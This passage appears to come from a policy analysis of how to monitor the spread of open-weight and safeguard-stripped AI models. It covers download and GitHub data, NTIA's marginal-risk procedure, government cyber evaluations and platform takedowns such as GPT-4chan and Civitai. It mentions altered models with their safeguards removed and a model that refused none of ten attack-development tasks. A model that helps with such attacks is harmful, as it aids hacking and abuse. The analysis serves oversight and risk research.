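A general language model without refusals has many uses. WYSU quotes Alice's chief executive, who said such models can help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and a terrorism researcher, who said police might use them to simulate attacks. The creator of the automated tool objects in principle to a few companies deciding which answers are acceptable. Other people want sexual fiction or are tired of models refusing innocent questions. Download counts therefore don't show how many people misuse these models. If 100,000 people use them, the count could be the same whether 10,000 of those people misuse them or only ten do.

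Applications built on a model can show more specifically how it is used. GitHub had urged policymakers to concentrate on finished applications, and 10a Labs searched GitHub for software that uses or recommends altered models. It found 1,643 projects and classified 411 of them (25 per cent) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It classified the other 1,232 as ambiguous. The projects had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes) in total, an average of about seven each, so most had probably attracted little attention.

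10a Labs concludes that information about applications is a better guide to deployment than information about models. This is plausible, although a project that looks like a hacking tool may belong to a student or a professional security tester. The timing of the growth in projects also supports the conclusion. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025, and the increase began to accelerate months before the surge in altered models. According to 10a Labs, the acceleration coincided with the maturing of Ollama's model catalogue. Anyone using the number of altered models to gauge deployment would have noticed the growth months late.

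### Links to incidents and victims

None of these studies compared distribution data with records of harm, for example by checking whether variants with more downloads caused more incidents. Researchers would need such a comparison to show that distribution data can predict harm.

The closest work traces misuse back to models. *Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024) investigated malicious services built on language models and identified eight models behind them, four of which it classed as uncensored. Two of those four were available to download from Hugging Face. The other two, OpenAI's Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, could not be downloaded by the public, and they were better than the first two at producing malicious code and phishing material.

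This is direct evidence that sellers of malicious services have used models from a public hub, but it does not show whether the models' popularity there could have served as a warning. The comparison with OpenAI's models also shows that monitoring open-weight distribution covers only part of the market, since sellers use closed models when those work better and they can get access. All four models are now several generations old. A later study, Lin, Li and colleagues' *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), focuses on uncensored models in cybercrime. According to 10a Labs, it identified 11,000 of them by applying machine learning to a small set of known examples.

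The other evidence is anecdotal. WYSU reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored AI to research a bombing, and that a user of a cybercrime forum recommended the automated tool to somebody who wanted help with scam calls. Such posts show that people with harmful aims know about these models, but not that anyone has used one to carry out a crime.

Deepfake variants are unusual because they often identify a possible victim by name. A researcher could look for fake images of that person and check whether more appear after the variant is posted. Researchers can also survey possible victims. Hawkins and colleagues cite a figure of 13 per cent of teenagers in the United Kingdom having experienced a sexually explicit deepfake image. But a victim will rarely know which model made the image, and Tse and colleagues note that the lack of reliable labels on AI-generated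 content also makes incidents harder to attribute. The best evidence may therefore be on offenders' own computers, which the police can examine but hubs and researchers cannot.

### Variants outside public view

All the searches of hubs find only models that someone has published and described recognisably. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on Civitai designed to produce photorealistic depictions of children, which the site forbids. Yet the IWF's figures imply that it assessed about 7,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2024. Someone who looked only at Civitai could have concluded that the problem did not exist. Hawkins and colleagues point out that people usually share this material in more restricted settings.

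How much an unsuccessful search should reassure an observer depends on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that someone has made a particular harmful variant, and let s be the probability that a search would find it if it exists. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that it exists is

P = 0.5(1 − s) / [0.5(1 − s) + 0.5] = (1 − s) / (2 − s)

If makers of such variants normally advertise them, s might be 0.9, and the probability falls to 9 per cent. If they normally hide them, s might be 0.1, and the probability falls only to 47 per cent, so the search provides almost no evidence. The value of s is probably lowest for the most serious material, because its makers have the most to lose by publishing it.

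The number of visible variants can also change over time. One of the three largest repackagers in 10a Labs' data disappeared from Hugging Face after the company had finished collecting data. A researcher who searched a few months later would have found none of that account's 936 compressed models there, though other people may have kept copies. When a platform enforces its rules more strictly, the visible count falls whether the variants have gone out of use or moved elsewhere. 10a Labs did not search ModelScope, private repositories or direct downloads, so it could not have tracked variants that moved there.

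The selection problem is less serious for harms that depend on large numbers of unskilled users, because whatever helps them find a variant also helps researchers find it. Convenience seems to matter even to programmers. In 10a Labs' data, 43 per cent of the projects mention Ollama in their instructions, while 14 per cent mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. One family of altered models is used in 30 per cent of the projects, mainly because Ollama's catalogue includes it. Someone monitoring a few such catalogues would see much of what unskilled people can easily obtain, but this would not help with harms that one capable person could cause with a single copy.

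Monitoring would still miss some harms by unskilled users. A teenager who wants fake pictures of a classmate is unlikely to find a model variant on Civitai already trained to depict her. Hawkins and colleagues found that people could train one with a consumer-grade computer and a small number of photographs, and someone who trains one for private use has no reason to upload it. The base model and the training software are public, but artists and hobbyists account for far more of their downloads than abusers do.

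Monitoring also misses how altered models are used on closed messaging services. Of the projects that 10a Labs found, 110 refer to Telegram, where developers can run an altered model as a bot that anyone can use by typing a message. The code is public on GitHub, so an observer can count the projects but cannot tell how many bots are running or how many people use them.

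## Turning indicators into thresholds and responses

Suppose downloads of language models that don't refuse requests double in a month. An official would still have to decide whether the increase justifies a response, and which response would help. GitHub told NTIA that monitoring could inform mitigations, but did not explain how to use the measurements to make these decisions. Four months later, NTIA proposed a procedure for doing so, based on marginal risk.

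### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is what a release adds to the risk from existing models and other tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* by Kapoor and colleagues (2024) is an influential source for the idea. Tse and colleagues cite it for the point that a model adds very little risk if it only reproduces what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reported broad agreement that policymakers should assess openness by marginal risk. Under its definition, a release can also lower a risk, for example by giving defenders a tool they can run on their own machines.

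NTIA counted a risk from an open-weight model as marginal only if the same risk did not come from closed models of the same class, from smaller models or ordinary software, or from open-weight models already in circulation. For example, if ordinary software creates the same phishing risk as a model that writes convincing phishing emails, that risk is not marginal. NTIA thought the comparison with existing open-weight models was relevant mainly to proposals to restrict weights, since nobody can take back the earlier models.

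Under the third condition, officials who compare each release only with the previous one can accept a series of small increases in risk that add up to a large one. Ten releases that each raise a risk by 5 per cent raise it by 63 per cent in total (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. NTIA also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one.

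The second condition excludes models with fewer than 10 billion weights because the executive order limited NTIA to larger ones. But NTIA acknowledged that people make child sexual abuse imagery and sexual deepfakes with models well below that size. Its definition therefore leaves out the harms for which distribution data are most informative.

Download counts cannot measure marginal risk by themselves. The formula for widespread harms, N × p × h, gives the total harm done with a model. To get the harm that its release added, an analyst also needs d, the share of misusers who would otherwise have done the same harm with another tool:

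marginal harm = N × p × h × (1 − d)

Suppose a general chat model has 1,000,000 users, 1 per cent of them misuse it, and 95 per cent of those misusers could manage just as well without it. Its release accounts for misuse by 500 people. Suppose a specialised model has 10,000 users, 10 per cent of them misuse it, and only 10 per cent of those misusers could manage just as well without it. Its release accounts for misuse by 900 people. If each misuse is equally serious, the specialised model has added nearly twice as much harm with a hundredth of the users.

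Downloads contain no information about d. Estimating it requires comparing the model with its alternatives, which Tse and colleagues say most evaluations still don't do systematically.

### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA considered three policies: restricting the release of weights, monitoring while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose the second because it expected monitoring to allow better-targeted measures. It also warned that the government would need staff in many agencies, that reporting requirements would burden small companies most, and that compulsory disclosure could expose trade secrets.

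In the first of the procedure's three steps, officials collect evidence. They do their own research, fund outside researchers, and encourage audits of closed models that are ahead of the open ones, requiring those audits where the law allows. They also maintain a portfolio of risks, including unlikely ones. Each risk has one or more indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a set of possible responses. Indicators can be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to manipulate things outside its own software, or societal, such as how widely people have adopted a particular system. NTIA stressed leading indicators, which give warning of capabilities that open-weight models do not yet have.

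In the second step, officials compare the indicators with the thresholds. They also have to decide which models to watch. The executive order had relied partly on size, and NTIA showed how quickly that criterion had aged. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, too small for the order's definition, outperformed the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on a number of benchmarks. NTIA proposed ten factors to consider instead:

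1. the number of parameters
2. the computing power used in training
3. the training data
4. the architecture and training methods
5. versatility
6. specific harmful uses that people have identified
7. access and adoption
8. emergence, meaning abilities that nobody explicitly trained the model to have
9. performance in evaluations
10. the kinds of information the model can process.

NTIA defined access and adoption as the number of people, organisations and systems that use a model "or are affected by" it. This is broader than a user count, since it also includes, for example, a woman whose face appears in a deepfake. NTIA did not rank the ten factors, and said their importance would depend on the situation.

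In the third step, officials act. A fact sheet issued with the report, NTIA (2024), describes thresholds as signals of a potential change in policy, so crossing one starts a discussion rather than automatically triggering a measure. NTIA wanted intervention only if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. The strictest response would ban all public access to a model. A milder one would let people use it through a host but not download it. NTIA expected that in many cases the most effective measures would reduce harm downstream instead of restricting the weights, for example through better filters for phishing emails, moderation of abusive content on social media, or controls on dangerous materials.

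NTIA applied this approach in July 2024 and found the evidence of marginal risk insufficient either to justify restricting weights or to rule out future restrictions. It argued that a ban would also cut off the research needed to settle the question. This argument is strongest for harms that build up gradually, since officials can observe the early cases and still prevent many later ones. It is weaker for a single catastrophic misuse, because officials might not have the evidence until the catastrophe happens.

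NTIA was frank that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or to respond effectively.

### The weapons grid

NTIA's appendix applies the procedure to one risk. Foundation models might let more people build a weapon, in smaller teams and with less coordination, which would make it more likely that a malicious person inside the United States builds and uses one. Evaluators rate two indicators. One is the level of expertise a person needs to make the weapon with the model's help, and the other is how hard the materials are to obtain. Each combination leads to a box with possible responses:

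| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
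| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Do nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

"Models" means restricting both open weights and access to closed models, for specific classes of model. "Materials" means restricting access to specific materials. "Fine-tuning" means security controls on customers who use certain kinds of data, such as biological data, to fine-tune closed models through an API. The fourth option is to do nothing.

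In NTIA's example, a person with a specialised master's degree can use a language model to make a weapon from materials that a specialist supplier may sell without legal restrictions. Under the grid, the responsible agency should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If the materials were heavily regulated, the grid's response for the same person would be "do nothing".

Restricting models is an option in 11 of the 16 boxes, but in none of the boxes for people with doctorates. NTIA does not explain why, but presumably someone with a doctorate gains little from the model, so restricting it would prevent little harm.

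NTIA meant the grid to illustrate a way of deciding, and left the actual thresholds to specialists. The grid records how much expertise a person needs with the model, but not how much they needed before. If someone with a master's degree could already have built the weapon from textbooks, the model has added nothing, yet this case falls in the same box as one where the person would previously have needed a doctorate. In the text of the appendix, NTIA does tell specialists to consider the additional help that the model provides. The grid could reflect this if evaluators recorded both levels of expertise and counted a drop from a doctorate to a master's degree as a one-column change.

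### Where spread could enter

The grid also contains no measure of spread. It is the same for a model with fifty users as for one with fifty million, even though the risk it addresses is an increase in the *number* of people able to make a weapon, and NTIA had listed adoption among its factors. The omission is partly defensible, because a single copy may be enough to cause the harm.

Spread still affects which response makes sense. In the case of the master's degree, if the developer has not yet released the weights, stopping the release could keep them from nearly everyone. If the weights have been public for two days and a few hundred people have downloaded them, removing them from the main hubs would reduce the number of later users but not affect existing copies. After millions of downloads and hundreds of derivatives, restricting the model would do little to stop a determined person,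 and the agency would have to rely on controlling the materials. An agency could add spread to the grid as a third indicator for choosing among the responses in a box.

For harms that many people commit on a small scale, spread belongs in the threshold itself. Suppose a measure would prevent a share r of the misuse of a model and would cost legitimate users C. The measure is worth considering when the harm it prevents exceeds its cost, which happens once the number of users passes

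N* = C / [r × p × h × (1 − d)]

where d is now the share of blocked misusers who would switch to another tool. Let the cost be $500,000 a year, and let the measure stop a fifth of misuse. If each misuser does $1,000 of harm a year and half of those blocked would switch, the threshold depends on p as follows:

| Share of users who misuse the model (p) | Threshold (N*) |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5,000,000 users |
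| 1% | 500,000 users |
| 10% | 50,000 users |

Nobody has a good estimate of p for language models without refusals, so an official could defend any of these thresholds. The range of defensible thresholds is narrower for a model trained to depict a particular woman, because a much larger share of its uses will be unwelcome to her. Thresholds based on spread should therefore work better for narrow classes of model than for all open-weight models together.

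N* is also proportional to the cost of the measure. If the measure cost legitimate users only $5,000, all three thresholds would be a hundred times lower. So officials can reasonably use low-cost measures early, on weak evidence, and keep expensive ones for cases where they know more about p and d.

### The policymaking runway

The most important leading indicator in NTIA's procedure is what the leading closed models can do, because open-weight models tend to gain the same capabilities later. NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway." A restriction works best during the runway because nobody can recall released weights.

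In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated that open-weight models were four months behind the best models of any kind. It compared them using an index that combines results from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from resampled results and treated the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations.

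This test is lenient because a model that is probably somewhat worse can still pass. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag rose to six months. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which had come out five months earlier.

The true gap may be longer. Epoch AI points out that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also mentions that companies hosting open-weight models sometimes run them badly, which lowers their scores in private tests and makes the gap look longer than it is.

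The runway also depends on the capability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking skills, giving models 70 short tasks and having them attack simulated computer networks. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before. On the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

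That range is slightly too short for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the networks than a closed model seven months older that had not been at the frontier. AISI has fewer network tests, so it treats their results as weaker evidence. It also cautions that the comparison does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large advances that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

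The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has made similar comparisons. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found the model's overall ability close to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking ability close to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI had earlier put DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly eight months behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The most recent estimate, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability.

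| Source | Published | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models, overall | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| The Decoder, reporting CAISI | Spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall and hacking | About 6 and 4 months |
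| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The figures don't show a clear trend. Epoch AI's estimate of the overall lag rose from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in 2026, while AISI's estimate fell over roughly the same period. A cautious official would plan for about four months and not rely on having longer.

A second delay matters for harms that depend on many users. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. So a capability might reach people who can rent or own large machines after four to eight months, and home users some months later. Officials worried about a skilled attacker have only the first period to act, while those worried about mass misuse also have at least part of the second.

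### How CAISI monitors Chinese models

CAISI's evaluations come closest to the monitoring that NTIA recommended. CAISI has tested several prominent Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek models in September 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers, so it did not need Z.ai's cooperation. On ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent, compared with 57.2 per cent for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that were openly malicious, but refused none of ten tasks that involved developing attacks and gave no reason for doing so. CAISI did not test versions with the safeguards removed, and described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse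 the model. Hubs carry thousands of altered models, so a misuser would not choose the version that CAISI tested.

The assessment is dated 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released the weights, but it quotes a stock-market value from 17 July, so the public version must be at least nine days later than that date. Testing that begins with a public download comes too late to inform the decision to release the weights.

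The next evaluation was published before the model's weights were. Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3 to customers on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but far behind the best closed models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, which the best models did in about 20 of 41 tasks.

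This was a useful warning. Four days before the planned release, defenders learned that anyone might soon be able to download a model that, once given initial access, sometimes breaks into small, poorly defended networks on its own. In NTIA's terms, the two institutes had collected and evaluated evidence, but they published no threshold for acting on it, so readers cannot tell what score would have led either government to object.

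CAISI also used distribution data in its evaluation of DeepSeek, reporting that downloads of the company's models from model-sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025, to about eleven times the earlier level (NIST, 2025). The increase is a reason to take findings of weak safeguards more seriously. However, the starting level was low because DeepSeek had released R1 only that January.

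Testing a few leading models by hand leaves out nearly everything else on the hubs. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists evaluating thousands of models as an unsolved problem. The models differ in design, new ones appear constantly, and the most informative tests, in which evaluators try to remove a model's safeguards by training it further, require a lot of computing power. Evaluators could at least use download counts to decide which derivatives to test first.

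### Does monitoring come too late?

The most serious objection to NTIA's procedure is the agency's own warning that, without better research and monitoring, evidence that would justify restricting weights might appear only after developers had released models with the dangerous capability. The objection is even stronger for distribution data, because nobody can count a model's downloads before it is public.

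A restriction on release can work only if testing, deciding and putting the decision into force together take less time than the runway:

t(test) + t(decide) + t(enforce) < runway

The dates of two real models show how tight the timing is. Suppose an American agency had been worried about the hacking ability of Claude Opus 4.6 and wanted rules in place before an open-weight model matched it. If the agency tested as fast as CAISI tested GLM-5.2, testing would take 22 days, going by the date on the assessment. If it then consulted the public as fast as NTIA did in 2024, that would take another 160 days, the time between the request for comment on 21 February and the report on 30 July.

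| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 | Actual |
| 27 February 2026 | The agency finishes testing and requests comments | Assumed: 22 days |
| 16 June 2026 | Z.ai releases the weights of GLM-5.2 | Actual |
| 6 August 2026 | The agency publishes its recommendations | Assumed: 160 days |

The runway was 131 days, but testing and consultation took 182, so the recommendations would have come out 51 days after the weights. Any binding rule would have come later still. Epoch AI's latest figure for hacking is a runway of six to seven months, which would have let the consultation end shortly before the weights came out or at about the same time. NTIA's full process in 2023 and 2024, from the executive order to the report, took nine months and ended in a recommendation to keep monitoring.

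Officials can avoid much of this delay by agreeing on thresholds and responses before any model reaches those thresholds, which is the purpose of NTIA's risk portfolio. If the agency in the example had decided in 2025 what score would trigger action and what measure it would take, it would have had 109 days left after testing. But deciding early requires officials to choose a response to a model they have never seen. The agency would also have needed Z.ai, a Chinese company, to comply, and NTIA acknowledged that restrictions on weights depend heavily on agreement between countries.

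Closed models can therefore provide a warning. Leading companies don't always release their most capable models, so a government allowed to test them before release can gain extra time. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, it reportedly does not yet cover open ones. For early warning, testing closed models is more urgent than testing open ones.

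Some harmful capabilities do not appear first in closed products, where evaluators could find them, so monitoring frontier models gives no advance warning. This may be the case for deepfakes of private individuals and abuse imagery, which people make with small open-weight image models that they have adapted themselves. Distribution data are more useful in such cases, because the harm grows with the number of users and a late response can still prevent part of it.

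A late response can also reduce harm while the weights remain available. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have similar help. When the makers of the Firefox browser repair a security flaw, the corrected code is public for a while before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3, but software makers could prepare for such attacks by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

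The objection therefore applies mainly to using monitoring to decide whether a developer may release a particular model. Download data can inform that decision only as a record of how earlier models spread. Officials could use that record to estimate how soon after the next release people will publish quantised copies and versions without safeguards, and to set the date by which defenders need to be ready.

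### Grading a release before and after

Developers can apply thresholds faster than governments because they control the release date. Tse and colleagues' framework is intended for them. It asks developers to judge four things together:

- *Deployment environment*: where and under what oversight people will run the model.
- *Threat source*: who or what might cause harm with it, from ordinary users to well-resourced groups.
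- *Enabling capability*: what the model can do after a skilled team has removed its safeguards and trained it further.
- *Societal resilience*: how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm.

A release crosses the threshold when the first three judgements together exceed what the fourth can offset. A model that is acceptable when most suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders could therefore be unacceptable when few do. Tse and colleagues also argue that open-weight models should reach the threshold at lower capability than closed ones, because the developer cannot filter requests or cut off users after release. They offer no scale or formula for combining the four judgements, so two honest developers could grade the same model differently.

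The grade places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights with ordinary documentation and tracks what happens next through any available feedback. In the yellow zone, the developer limits or delays access, such as by admitting approved researchers first or offering the model only through an API while it considers releasing the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly argues for release tiers based on demonstrated safety and the context of use.

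Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Z.AI let selected security partners examine the model first, then opened it to more users and through an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI staff helped write the framework, so the company is endorsing its own conduct. The Firefox result shows that the published model was still capable of serious attacks, although the partners may have used the time before publication to repair other weaknesses.

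The framework scales evaluation effort to a model's position relative to the closed frontier. Models beyond the frontier get the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring. Those level with it get standard tests, and those well below it get simplified ones. Tse and colleagues also draw on *Open Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov et al., 2026), which calls for evaluations designed for open-weight release. Evaluators usually test a closed model as the product the company runs, but open weights will exist in many altered versions, so evaluators need to try fine-tuning, merging and other modifications themselves and judge the release by the worst result.

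Measuring effort by a model's distance from the frontier suits the risk of advanced cyberattacks or biological weapons, but it suits deepfakes poorly because the image models involved are often small and old. A sudden rise in their use can matter more than any gain in capability. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat their tests when the training data, architecture, tools or form of release change. Developers could sensibly also repeat them when downloads rise sharply or a popular version without safeguards appears.

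Adoption data become most important if a model moves into the red zone after its release. This could happen if evaluators discover a new way to draw out a dangerous ability, or if a society's defences weaken. Suspension is no longer possible at that point, and Tse and colleagues say that mitigation must shift to "ecosystem-level responses". These include tracing derivatives to the base model, sharing warnings and incident reports, and checking comparable closed services for patterns of abuse that might also be occurring with downloaded copies. Most of these measures require someone to keep track of where the model has gone.

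Tse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled who is responsible when people modify a released model for harmful purposes. They expect identity checks and the monitoring of use to fall to distribution platforms and companies that run the model for others, because the original developer no longer controls access.

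## What distribution platforms can do, and what happened when they acted

GitHub gave NTIA no evidence for its fifth premise, that measures applied through distribution channels reduce risk with acceptable downsides. The best evidence now comes from a few cases in which a platform or developer restricted a model and journalists or researchers later looked for copies. These cases show fairly clearly where the copies went, but they are much weaker evidence of whether fewer people used the models.

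### The case for acting through platforms

Tse and colleagues call distribution platforms and downstream deployers "the main remaining levers" once weights are public, citing AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025). A model hub stores the files, so it can stop serving one without the developer's or user's cooperation. It also has written rules, a way to report violations, and records of which account uploaded each file. Because a few hubs carry so much of the traffic, a decision by one of them can affect nearly everyone who would have found a model by browsing.

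But hubs are only one part of the supply chain. According to Tse and colleagues' summary, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group of companies, universities and civil society organisations, pointed out in July 2024 that model providers, adapters, hosting services and application developers each have different means of reducing risk. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) searched eight hubs for image models advertised for uses that at least one major hub prohibits or restricts, and found 23,947, most of them for sexual content. Two inference hosts, Runware and SogniAI, offered 3,930 of these models to customers, and a host that already has a copy of a model can keep serving it after a hub deletes it.

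### Seven measures, from a label to a shared blocklist

The table orders the measures by how much they restrict. Hugging Face's triggers come from its policy as of May 2026, which ConductAtlas, a website that tracks platforms' terms, summarises in *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Civitai's come mainly from Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025). GitHub's come from its acceptable-use rules, which it extended in 2024 to cover tools for making sexual images of people without their consent.

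| Measure | Condition of availability affected | Cost to lawful users | Trigger in written policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning or required documentation | None directly | A click for visitors, some writing for uploaders | Hugging Face: uploaders must reduce the risk of misuse before posting content that could help generate child abuse or pro-terror material |
| Exclusion from search and recommendations | Finding | A smaller audience; users need a link | Civitai, April to May 2025: depiction of a real person |
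| Age or identity check | Obtaining | Loss of anonymity; some people lack suitable documents | Hugging Face's notice for sensitive content asks only for a click |
| Gating | Public status and obtaining | Delay; personal details go to the uploader | Hugging Face: the uploader's choice, off by default |
| Removal of a file | Public status, finding and obtaining, on that platform | Loss of the model; programs that fetch it stop working | Hugging Face: clear violations of its policy or the law. GitHub: projects designed for prohibited uses. Civitai since May 2025: any depiction of a real person |
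| Suspension of an account | The same, for everything the account holds | Loss of unrelated files | Hugging Face: violations of its policy |
| Sharing file fingerprints | Obtaining, on every participating platform | One platform's mistake spreads to the others | None yet in common; Wang and colleagues propose it |

None of these measures directly affects whether people can run a model they already have.

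A warning barely inconveniences lawful users, but the platform has to know which models need one. Hugging Face labels some repositories "not for all audiences", and ConductAtlas describes the click-through notice as a disclosure tool, not a verified access control. Wang and colleagues found that, of the Hugging Face repositories that held archived copies of models from their study, only 11.68 per cent had the label and 80.47 per cent had no model card or an empty one. A rule requiring a meaningful card would give moderators a simple reason to hide most of these repositories until the uploaders explained what they contained. But it could also help a harmful variant find users, since popular models tend to have longer descriptions.

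Exclusion from search affects only people who browse, not those who follow a link or use a program that fetches the model by name.

According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, gating requires users to share their username and email address with the model's author, who can ask for more information. The author grants access to individuals, not whole organisations, and often uses gating to share an early research model before a wider release. Gating suits a developer who wants to limit a model's spread, but it does little about an uploader who wants a harmful model to spread. If a platform forced that uploader to gate a deepfake model, the person who made it would receive the downloaders' email addresses.

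If a platform verified identities itself, it would hold a record linking named people to every sensitive model they had downloaded. A leak or a legal demand could expose all of them, including researchers who study extremism and adults who want to write sexual fiction in private. Some platforms would rather lose users than run such checks. In July 2025, Civitai blocked visitors from the United Kingdom instead of introducing the age checks that British law required, so lawful adult users there lost access too.

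Suspending accounts removes files efficiently when a few people upload most of them. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 archived model files to 942 Hugging Face repositories belonging to 424 accounts. But two of the repositories held the same 9,982 files, of which the study had identified only 365 as harmful. Deleting either repository would also remove the other 9,617, though some of those may have been harmful too.

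A file fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file's contents, for example with the widely used SHA-256 method. Identical files always have the same code, and different files practically never share one by accident, so a platform that blocks exact matches avoids the false matches that make statistical tests of lineage hard to use on a whole hub. But changing a single weight, or even a note in the file's header, gives a completely different code, so quantised and merged versions would pass unnoticed. Platforms could catch some of these by comparing weights, but they would need to exchange the model files or samples of the weights, and keeping copies of banned models creates its own risks.

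### GPT-4chan

Hugging Face took several of these measures in quick succession in June 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and popular YouTuber, had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on more than three years of posts from 4chan's politics board. The board is notorious for racist abuse. He named the new model GPT-4chan, uploaded it to Hugging Face, and had bots use it to post thousands of messages on the board without telling the other users.

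Hugging Face at first left the model up, partly because its page warned clearly about its limitations, but switched off the widget that let visitors try it in a browser. After criticism from other researchers, it restricted access and then disabled downloads, all within days. Switching off the widget affected people without the hardware or skill to run the model themselves, while disabling downloads affected everyone who did not yet have a copy.

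Copies of GPT-4chan remained available through the Internet Archive and BitTorrent. The instructions for text-generation-webui, a popular program for running models at home, later included a torrent link, a direct download link and a note that Hugging Face had shut the model down. So an ordinary user who had heard of the model could still get it from a page that explained how to run it.

There appears to be no published count of how many people downloaded GPT-4chan through these other channels, so nobody can say how much difference the restriction made. Publicity about the restriction may have attracted some users who would otherwise have ignored the model. The bots had already done their harm before the restriction, and limiting downloads could not have stopped Kilcher from running more.

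### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai acted on a far larger scale. On 23 April 2025 it banned several kinds of sexual content, stopped creators from earning money from depictions of real people, and made those depictions harder to find. The technology news site 404 Media attributed the changes to pressure from payment processors (*Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). On 22 May Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images based on real people.

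The ban covered harmless pictures as well as sexual deepfakes, private individuals as well as celebrities, and fan art of a film character who resembled the actor. Civitai said it had to finish the removals that week to continue talks with specialist payment companies. It also cited new laws in the United States and Europe and said it was working on ways to verify consent so that some models might return.

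Civitai's announcement contained no figures for downloads, victims or misuse. Monitoring still had some influence, because journalists had already been documenting how people used the site's models. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* describes the earlier rule changes as a response to the payment companies and the outlet's own reporting. Publicity probably mattered mainly because it threatened Civitai's ability to take payments, so a site that did not depend on payment processors would have had less reason to respond.

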